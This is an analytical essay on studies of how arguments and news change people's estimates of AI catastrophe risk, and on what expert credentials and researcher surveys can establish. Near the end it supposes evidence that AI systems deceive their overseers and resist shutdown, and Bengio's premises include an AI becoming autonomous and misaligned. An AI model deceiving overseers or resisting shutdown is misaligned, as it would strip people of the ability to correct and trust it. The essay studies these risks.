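In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to read an essay and say how concerned they were about AI risk. More than 3,600 took part. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* explains that Alexander assigned each reader one of five essays based on the last digit of their date of birth. Four essays, including one of his own, argued that advanced AI is dangerous. The fifth, a placebo, asked whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay.

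Average concern rose by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers of the four AI essays ended up more concerned than readers of the placebo, and none of the four essays was clearly more persuasive than the others. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, but about 1,280 people did not return for the second survey. One commenter wondered whether some had stayed away because the subject sickened them, which would matter a good deal for any theory about anxiety.

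Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. Readers became a little more inclined to think that a superintelligence would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8) and that it would defeat humanity (from 6.8 to 7.1). They may have accepted particular claims in the essays, or become more worried in general and raised all their answers. Alexander thought the second explanation was possible, but the data were too noisy to distinguish between them.

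The 38% of participants who had only a little familiarity with AI risk moved by 0.8 points. Alexander did not think this differed much from the overall average of 0.5. But if the less familiar 38% moved by 0.8, the rest must have moved by only about 0.3:

(0.5 − 0.38 × 0.8) / 0.62 ≈ 0.3

The newcomers' views shifted more than twice as much as those of the better-informed readers, but without a margin of error it is hard to say how reliable the difference is.

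The main weakness is that the participants already liked Alexander's writing and could probably guess what he hoped to find. A commenter suggested that some had agreed out of politeness. Alexander replied that several readers of the placebo had asked him what it had to do with AI, so not all of them had seen through the design. Another commenter found four people in the data who gave the highest rating to human-level AI arriving within a century, turning hostile and winning, yet rated their own concern at 1 or 2. They may have expected somebody else to solve the problem, but a study that measured only concern would have counted them as sceptics.

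The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such dangers, tested news coverage instead. In December 2022 it showed each of 500 American and Dutch adults one article or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*. Everyone saw a warning, so there was no control group to show how much the answers would have changed anyway.

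The Observatory also asked participants to list the most likely causes of extinction before and after hearing the arguments. It counted a person as more aware if AI moved up their list, and treated a move down the same as no move. On average, 40% counted as more aware, but random changes of mind could only raise that figure.

Women's estimates rose about 4.3 points more than men's. This is weak, indirect evidence that anxiety makes people easier to alarm. Women score somewhat higher than men on neuroticism on average, but the men and women may also have differed in how much they already knew about AI. People with a bachelor's degree moved about 3 points more than people with other levels of education, which does not suggest that the warnings worked mainly on the uneducated.

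A second round in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven news items, produced average rises of about 4 to 11 points. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x risk in the news* suggests that trusted outlets persuaded more people. Yet the largest rise and one of the smallest both came from articles in Time, the first by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the second by two other writers. Trust in the magazine cannot explain that difference. The comparison was also between news items, so it does not show that the people who trusted an outlet were the ones whose views changed.

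### Short arguments and headlines

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants gave their p(doom), read one short argument, rated how compelling it was and gave their p(doom) again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 7% of the time, so the poll is only modest evidence that the arguments persuaded anybody.

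In the first round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments below each argument. For example, one argument holds that humans dominate other species through superior abilities, so an AI with greater abilities would dominate humans. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* replies that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not come to dominate them. In that round, 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. The sample was tiny, and AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of randomly choosing who saw the counterarguments, which would have been better. Still, chance alone would rarely produce a split as lopsided as 21 to 7.

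One of the eleven texts was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it contained only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%. So a high rating for an argument is poor evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

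The changes in p(doom) made somewhat more sense than the ratings. The music text was third worst at raising it, and the arguments that AI Impacts considered weakest also did roughly worst. An appeal to expert opinion came last, possibly because the experts' figures, between 0.4% and 5%, were lower than many participants' own estimates. Arguments about people misusing power or dangerous tools did better than arguments about hostile machines. If people were receptive because of films about robots, one would expect the opposite order.

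In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported much larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

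The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline statistically significant and disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

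These experiments also help show whether frightening news makes people more alarmed about everything. In the first, the catastrophe headlines also raised ratings for present harms, by 0.18 points, but the effect was smaller and less certain in the third. Readers seem to have responded mostly to what the headlines were about. These experiments have better controls than the other studies, but headlines contain little argument, and the researchers measured responses only once, immediately afterwards. The article gives group averages, so it does not show whose ratings changed.

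Some campaigners believe that talk of extinction repels most people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. Of six themes, existential risk scored lowest, while jobs and children scored highest. The researchers, who want more public pressure for AI regulation, explain the result partly by people's tendency to defend themselves against reminders of death.

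But messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and they scored higher. Stories about children who killed themselves after talking to chatbots are reminders of death too, and focus group participants brought them up repeatedly. The least popular of six messages could still change people's estimates, since the test measured preference and not belief. In the Observatory's surveys, a warning about extinction raised the average estimate every time. If most people pushed such thoughts away, at least some of those averages would probably have fallen.

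### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

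In the survey, participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to impede them. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed where they were.

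| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

The pattern is clear, but the bottom row includes only ten people, all self-described experts. If each had had the same 22% chance of moving up as the group above them, there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of them did. Kestin and Soares tentatively suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments.

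The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their initial estimates were far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a very similar question in 2023 was 5%. The extra assumption about unimpeded companies probably explains some of the gap. About half of the 180 people present are missing from the comparison, including 40 who answered only the first survey. If none of those 40 changed their minds, counting them would reduce the average rise from 6.4 points to about 4.4.

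Social pressure is harder to estimate. People who had just listened to Soares for an hour may have felt expected to give a higher answer, though nobody could see their answers. They also became more confident in their estimates, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain the most confidence. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but an eloquent speaker with a bad argument might also make an audience more confident.

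The study had no control group, and one of its two authors gave the talk it evaluated. A second evening with an equally skilled sceptical speaker would have been a useful comparison. If the newcomers there had lowered their estimates by 12 points, the Harvard result would be better evidence of how easily newcomers follow a speaker than of the strength of the case for catastrophe.

The survey also asked about familiarity only after the talk. Hearing several new arguments might have made some people realise how little they had known, and so describe themselves as less familiar than they would have before the talk. That alone could make the people who learned the most, and changed their minds the most, look like newcomers.

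In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) reported a reading experiment with 815 participants. Most of them read neutral explanations of AI that either did or did not describe it in human terms. For example, one version included the remark that nobody understands how language models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions the researchers measured. This result is slight evidence against the theory that people fear AI because writers describe it as a person, though such wording may still matter over years of exposure.

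Another 97 participants in the same experiment read excerpts about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues had asked different questions on that subject before and after the reading to avoid repetition, and any difference between the questions would obscure a real change. The same problem affects the result on safety testing. Readers of the neutral packets had answered the same two sets of questions and could have served as a control group, but the researchers analysed the Doomsday readers on their own.

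### Why newcomers move more

| Study | Participants | What they read or heard | Control group | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex, 2016 | More than 3,600 blog readers | A long essay | Yes | +0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | 500 Americans and Dutch | An article or video | No | +6.8 points in the chance of extinction |
| AI Impacts, 2024 (main round) | 500 Americans | A short argument | A text about music | +1.3 points in p(doom) |
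| Hoes and Gilardi, 2024 | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Five headlines | Yes | About +0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | 89 members of an audience | A talk and discussion | No | +6.4 points in p(doom) |

The two largest changes in probability come from the studies without a control group. Something other than persuasion may have caused much of the change, or an hour with a speaker may persuade people more than a paragraph on a screen. Nobody has tested both formats on the same kind of audience.

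The best-supported predictor of who changes their mind is whether the arguments are new to them. This pattern appeared at Harvard and, more weakly, among Alexander's readers. It would also help to explain why the superforecasters and AI specialists who debated each other for weeks hardly converged. One would expect it from reasonable people, who should change their estimates when an argument is new to them but not when they have already heard it several times.

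One would also expect this from suggestible people who have not yet made up their minds. And those who found the argument convincing may have changed their minds years ago, so that the people who already know the argument are either worried or unimpressed by it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to vary the quality of the argument as well as its novelty.

A survey's answer format can create apparent changes of mind or hide real ones. In the AI Impacts polls, people who used a slider changed their answers in both directions much more often than people who chose from buttons, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice on a slider. The button group gave lower estimates to begin with, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1% to 5%" made small numbers seem reasonable. The lowest range in the Harvard survey was "under 5%", so a sceptic whose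 estimate rose fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%, would have been recorded as not changing. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would have been counted as moving 20 points.

The effect of counterarguments is less clear. They reversed the direction in which opinion moved in the small AI Impacts round, yet Kestin raised several at Harvard and the audience still became more worried. Soares could answer each of Kestin's objections, whereas the counterarguments in the poll came last and went unanswered. One reader of the AI Impacts results proposed adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether the direction would reverse again, which would mean that people were following whoever spoke last.

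### A test of who is persuadable

None of these studies reports whether anxious people changed their views more than calm ones, or whether people who trust long theoretical arguments changed theirs more than people who don't. The nearest evidence comes from research on other risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with an AI system's help. In one experiment, the story was about cuts to science funding delaying the participant's appointment with a medical specialist, and in another it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting everyday life. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same issue, and others wrote with the AI system about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

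The researchers then looked for traits that predicted who was affected. In both experiments, the exercise made the issue feel closer to people's own lives than unrelated writing did, especially for people who knew little about it. Participants' personal distress predicted a smaller effect in the experiment on science funding and, in a different comparison, a larger one in the experiment on satellites. Neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of traits tested. These results give no reason to think distressed people are easier to persuade, though fear of extinction might work differently from worry about satellites.

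Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that people can feel closer to a problem without becoming much more willing to act on it. Compared with unrelated writing, writing the story made science funding feel much more personal, by 0.8 standard deviations, but support for funding rose by only 0.1 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance.

A study of AI risk could follow the same plan. A week before the reading, participants would fill in a neuroticism questionnaire and take a short quiz on the arguments about AI, since people judge their own familiarity poorly. They would also rate some theoretical arguments about unrelated subjects, to show how far they trust that kind of reasoning. Finally, they would give their p(doom) twice, a few days apart, to show how much a person's answer varies when nobody has tried to change it.

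The researchers would then randomly assign each person one of four anonymous texts of equal length: a good argument for expecting catastrophe, a good argument against expecting it, a seriously flawed argument for expecting it, and an article about AI and music. Sceptics and worried experts would have to agree on the flaw in advance. The flawed text could use an argument listed by AI Impacts, that AI will have large effects and large effects bring large risks. AI Impacts points out that the same could be said of electricity. Everyone would give their p(doom) again right after reading and a month later, along with a separate answer about how much the subject had troubled them.

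To find out whether anxiety matters, the researchers would compare the good case with the music article:

change in p(doom) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂A + b₃(T × A)

Here T is 1 for people who read the good case and 0 for people who read about music, and A is 1 for the more anxious half and 0 for the calmer half. b₁ is the effect of the argument on calm people, and b₂ allows for any change in anxious people's answers that would happen without the argument. The important term is b₃, the extra effect of the argument on anxious people. If b₃ were 4 points, anxiety would make people more responsive to the case for catastrophe, but there could be several reasons for this. The other texts would help to separate those reasons, as these invented results show.

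| Text | Calm readers | Anxious readers, if they are easier to persuade of anything | Anxious readers, if they are drawn to frightening conclusions | Anxious readers, if they judge these arguments better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good case for catastrophe | +4 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Good case against | −4 | −8 | −2 | −8 |
| Flawed case for catastrophe | +2 | +4 | +8 | 0 |
| AI and music | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

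Only the middle of the three columns for anxious readers would support the critics. In the last column, anxious people would be the better guides, because the flawed case would not persuade them. The researchers could make the same comparisons for people who trust long theoretical arguments.

A study comparing how the arguments affect anxious and calm people has to be large. If individual changes in p(doom) have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting an average effect of 4 points requires about 440 people. Detecting a 4-point difference between the effects on anxious and calm people requires four times as many, about 1,760, and testing all four texts brings the total to about 3,500. Hoes and Gilardi recruited three times that number.

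One text would probably shift most people's views by a few points at most, while critics are mainly interested in people whose views have shifted much more. Anxiety might contribute to these larger shifts by leading some readers to look for more material. To test this, the researchers could end the session by offering everyone the same list of articles, half alarming and half reassuring, and record which ones people opened over the following month.

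## What credentials can and cannot establish

People often respond to psychological explanations of concern about AI catastrophe by pointing out who is worried. They argue that if the most accomplished people in the field fear a catastrophe, the fear can hardly be a psychological symptom. Critics use credentials too, when they ask what entitles a particular alarmist to an opinion. Both sides ask listeners to judge a claim by the person making it. That is sometimes reasonable, but a person's standing supports some conclusions much better than others.

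### Famous names and short careers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* for scientists and executives to sign. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People cited credentials again after Coxon resigned. Two days later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

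The expertise of people like Hinton refutes one version of the psychological explanation, the claim that people fear AI because they don't understand it. It is a poor answer to the claim that anxiety causes the fear, because brilliant, prizewinning scientists can also be anxious. Isaac Newton calculated from his study of biblical prophecy that the world would not end before 2060, and his achievements in physics are no reason to accept that date.

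The names don't show that the premises are true, either. Yann LeCun shared the same Turing Award and thinks the fear is badly mistaken, so the award is no guide to which of the three winners is right. People who signed also committed themselves to less than many readers suppose. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign sincerely, because even a 1% chance of everyone dying is serious.

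Testimony is more useful when it comes with reasons. Hinton has argued that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones because many copies of a program can learn different things at once and share the results almost instantly, while people pass on knowledge slowly, through language. This claim deserves weight because it is about computers, which Hinton has spent his life working on. But it supports only the first premise, that AI will become far more capable than people, and leaves open whether people could keep control.

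In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio writes that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", and works through the objections one at a time. His wish is some evidence that he did not adopt the belief because it pleased him, but it is not evidence against anxiety, since anxious people also want reassurance.

The opposite error is to dismiss a claim because the speaker lacks standing. Critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky often mention that he has no university degree. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, introduces Coxon as someone who reportedly worked at Anthropic for "a grand total of about six weeks", or a few months at most. One of her other objections, that he did not say how AI would kill everyone, would still apply if he had worked there for ten years.

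If Coxon reports that Anthropic's safety work is inadequate, he may not have seen enough of it in his six weeks there to judge. His short stay matters less for his claims about OpenAI, where he had spent most of the previous three years. It hardly matters for the claim that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, because anyone can look for a published method.

### Five per cent of what

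A list of signatures leaves out everyone who declined to sign. Both sides prefer to cite surveys, though different ones, because a survey can also count people who are not worried.

AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in October 2023, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 people took part, 15% of those who received the invitation. Each answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and nearly all answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI.

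| What the researchers gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming that machines can one day do every task better than people | 5% | 9% |

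The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%. A journalist can therefore honestly report either "5%" or "16%" from the same question. About half the researchers gave a figure below 10% on every version of the question.

The second row should not be higher than the first. Extinction through loss of control of advanced AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so the first question already includes everything in the second. Yet the group asked about the narrower danger gave the higher average, and with samples of 661 and 1,321 people, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made catastrophe easier to imagine. This is the conjunction fallacy that Yudkowsky warned about, and it occurred among researchers who work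 with probabilities professionally.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from people AI Impacts had invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, read the questions and declined. He complained that many came from a "doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. That assumption applies to the bottom row of the table, where the mean is lowest, so it cannot explain the figures for extinction.

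Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. This is a better objection, because nobody can tell what respondents had in mind. One may have pictured a robot uprising and another a slow loss of influence to automated companies. Katja Grace, who leads the project, partly accepts this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

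Other critics suspected bias in who ran the survey and who answered it. Some of AI Impacts' money comes from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace told Scientific American that it is worth finding out whether most researchers consider the risk real, and that she has written at length about the counterarguments. She answers the charge of a skewed sample by pointing out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50 whatever their views, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She also found that the median was 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines, the same as in the full sample.

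That last result shows that committed campaigners did not produce the 5%. But it also shows that people who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as the whole group, so the figure looks less like a conclusion drawn from expertise. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and Grace's evidence supports him here. She replies that a rough guess from thousands of informed people is better than an unspoken assumption that everything will be fine, and she does not claim that the figure is a reliable forecast.

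Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers in their survey how far people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. Many AI researchers evidently think the public worries for bad reasons, even though a majority of those surveyed also see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction.

### The survey in which 3% named extinction

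Sceptics usually cite a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, carried out in the summer of 2024 and reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The survey team thought that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as prophets and hides their doubts, so they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let people answer in their own words. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

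The two surveys' results are compatible, though supporters of this one sometimes present it as a refutation of the other. Suppose every researcher in the world put the chance of extinction at 5% and worried most about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and the London team would report that nobody named extinction. A person's greatest worry depends on how likely a harm is, how soon it will come and whether they can do anything about it. The two groups of researchers actually surveyed look rather alike. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 different scenarios deserved, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario.

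The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4%, as were advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). Adding all five gives 12% at most, and probably less, since one answer could fall into several categories. That would make fears of this general kind about as common as fear of malicious use, though some of the answers in those categories were not about catastrophe. One person listed under "advanced AI" wrote only that AGI was the most interesting worry. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across the board.)

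Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she sorted most of the survey answers by hand, and that they are useful for showing what researchers worry about, not for predicting anything. If so, the survey can correct the impression that AI researchers talk about little besides extinction, but it cannot show that the risk is small.

The London survey is larger, but a smaller share of the people it invited took part. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who opened the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of the 99,516 invited. A low response rate leaves more room for bias, though it does not prove that the results are biased.

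AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about the future, and 38% said the same of faster progress. These two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them gives only a hint that opinion has moved. A researcher might also want to slow down because of job losses, or because the labs are careless, and still think extinction very unlikely.

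### Choosing between experts

Most people rightly accept a doctor's reading of an X-ray without studying radiology. The difficulty comes when two doctors disagree. In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five things a layperson can look at in such cases: how well each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree with each, how people qualified to judge them have rated them (including through degrees and prizes), what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

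Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the layperson's best evidence. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe against outcomes, because no such catastrophe has happened and an extinction would leave nobody to do the checking. The best substitute is the forecasters' record on questions that can be checked, which is mixed. In the 2022 tournament, specialists underestimated AI's progress, though by less than superforecasters did. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' forecasts shifted with the wording of the question. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and in every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

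Other forecasters have done better. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI checked predictions made largely by people early in their careers in AI, and found that their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy is some evidence for worried people's judgment about the speed of progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone will lose control of AI, for which no comparable test exists.

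Counting heads has problems too, because copied opinions add no evidence, as with a guru's followers in Goldman's example. Real experts are seldom that slavish, but they read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n people make equally large errors, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, their average is about as accurate as that of this many fully independent people:

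n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the opinions of 2,778 researchers have a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, they provide about as much evidence as 10 independent opinions. Surveying another 10,000 people would hardly change that. Nobody knows the true correlation for opinions about AI catastrophe, but the example shows why the views of thousands of experts can be much weaker evidence than they sound, whether or not those experts are worried.

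### Whose subject is it?

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later claimed that large doses of vitamin C could prevent colds and treat cancer. Clinical trials did not support these claims. In his 2019 paper "Epistemic Trespassing", Nathan Ballantyne uses that term for experts who pass judgment on a question in another field, where they lack the evidence or the skills to judge well. Trespassers are often confident, because they are used to being right and do not know enough about the new field to notice their mistakes.

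Whether Hinton is trespassing depends on which field the question belongs to. Ballantyne observes that many questions belong to several at once, and the risk of an AI catastrophe is plainly one of these. Bengio divides it into four statements, each of which assumes that governments make no relevant new rules:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
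- B: if so, somebody will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: if A is true, somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

He then combines their probabilities:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

(By "catastrophe" he means more than extinction or loss of control. He includes severe damage to democracy and human rights.)

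A and C are about AI. B is about criminals, terrorists and reckless governments, and D is about police work, computer security, public health and armies. Suppose two people agree that A has a probability of 60%, and B and C 50% each. The chance that B or C happens is then 75%, and the chance that A happens along with at least one of them is 45%. If one person thinks existing defences would work 90% of the time, she should put the overall risk at 4.5%. If the other thinks they would work 40% of the time, he should put it at 27%. This sixfold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about D, the statement to which a Turing Award is least relevant. Bengio himself says that the exercise needs expertise in several areas besides AI.

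If AI researchers trespass beyond their expertise when they estimate the whole risk, so do most of the people who contradict them. A psychologist who calls the fear irrational without studying AI is judging a technical question from outside the field. A superforecaster knows how often predictions fail, but may know little about how developers train a language model. Ballantyne's idea therefore applies to both sides, and it supports asking each expert about the part they know and discounting their confidence about the rest.

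Even within AI, people disagree about who counts as an expert. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who was invited to take the AI Impacts survey but did not respond, complained to Scientific American that it left out the leading AI ethics conferences. Including them might have lowered the survey's estimates of extinction risk. Inviting only people who work on controlling advanced AI would surely have raised the estimates, but a critic could then object that the survey had polled people who already believed in the risk.

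### Choosing a job to fit one's views

Philosophers who specialise in religion are far more likely to believe in God than other philosophers are. Perhaps studying the arguments convinces them, but believers are also more likely to choose the subject. The same problem arises in AI safety. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new AI graduates are worried about catastrophe. If half of the worried graduates and 2% of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 50 worried people and 18 unworried ones. A survey of these recruits would find almost three-quarters of them worried, even if the work had changed nobody's mind.

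The same process can make other groups look too calm. People who think advanced AI may kill everyone have a reason not to help build it, and some who do build it resign, as Coxon did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such optimists may expect powerful AI sooner but also expect it to do more good.

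Views differ between workplaces. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at universities and the largest AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may believe in rapid growth because they have seen unpublished results, because they joined a company that shared their expectations, or because the value of their shares depends on it, and interview answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

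A survey could separate some of these influences by asking people for their p(doom) when they begin a doctorate and again every two years, wherever they end up working. If those who go into safety were already more worried than the others at the start, and the gap does not grow, their later expertise has little to do with their concern. If the two groups' estimates start out similar and later diverge, something about the work is changing their minds, which could be evidence or the influence of colleagues.

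### How much weight a layperson can give

Expert opinion is a good reason not to dismiss the danger out of hand. Someone who has never thought about AI catastrophe and assumes the chance is one in a million should raise that estimate on learning that most of the researchers in a large survey gave at least 5%, even after allowing for loose wording and shared mistakes. A badly phrased question alone would not make all of those researchers wrong by a factor of 50,000.

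AI researchers' credentials are a poor reason to prefer an estimate of 5% to one of 1% or 20%. A change in wording doubled the researchers' median estimate, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave less than half a per cent, and there is no record of success to help us choose between the two groups. A layperson who relies only on other people's judgment should probably treat a wide range of figures as plausible and distrust anyone who offers a precise one. They can reasonably trust AI researchers more about how AI works and how fast it is improving than about how armies or governments will respond.

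Someone who borrows a number also doesn't know when to change it. Suppose two people both put the risk at about 6%. One took the figure from a survey, and the other got it by giving each of the four premises an even chance (0.5⁴ ≈ 6%). Then convincing evidence appears that AI systems will deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, which makes the third premise almost certain. The second person can work out that the risk has roughly doubled, to 12.5%, while the first has to wait for the next survey. If the evidence had instead shown that the premise was false, the second person could have cut her estimate for this route to almost zero.

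Applying Goldman's tests also involves examining the arguments. A layperson may be unable to judge whether a technical claim is true, but can often see whether one side has answered the other's best objection or changed the subject. Readers can do this with Bengio's list of questions and answers, or with Gary Marcus's challenge to explain how a superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone who follows one such exchange to its end will learn something about the danger that they couldn't learn from a list of signatures.
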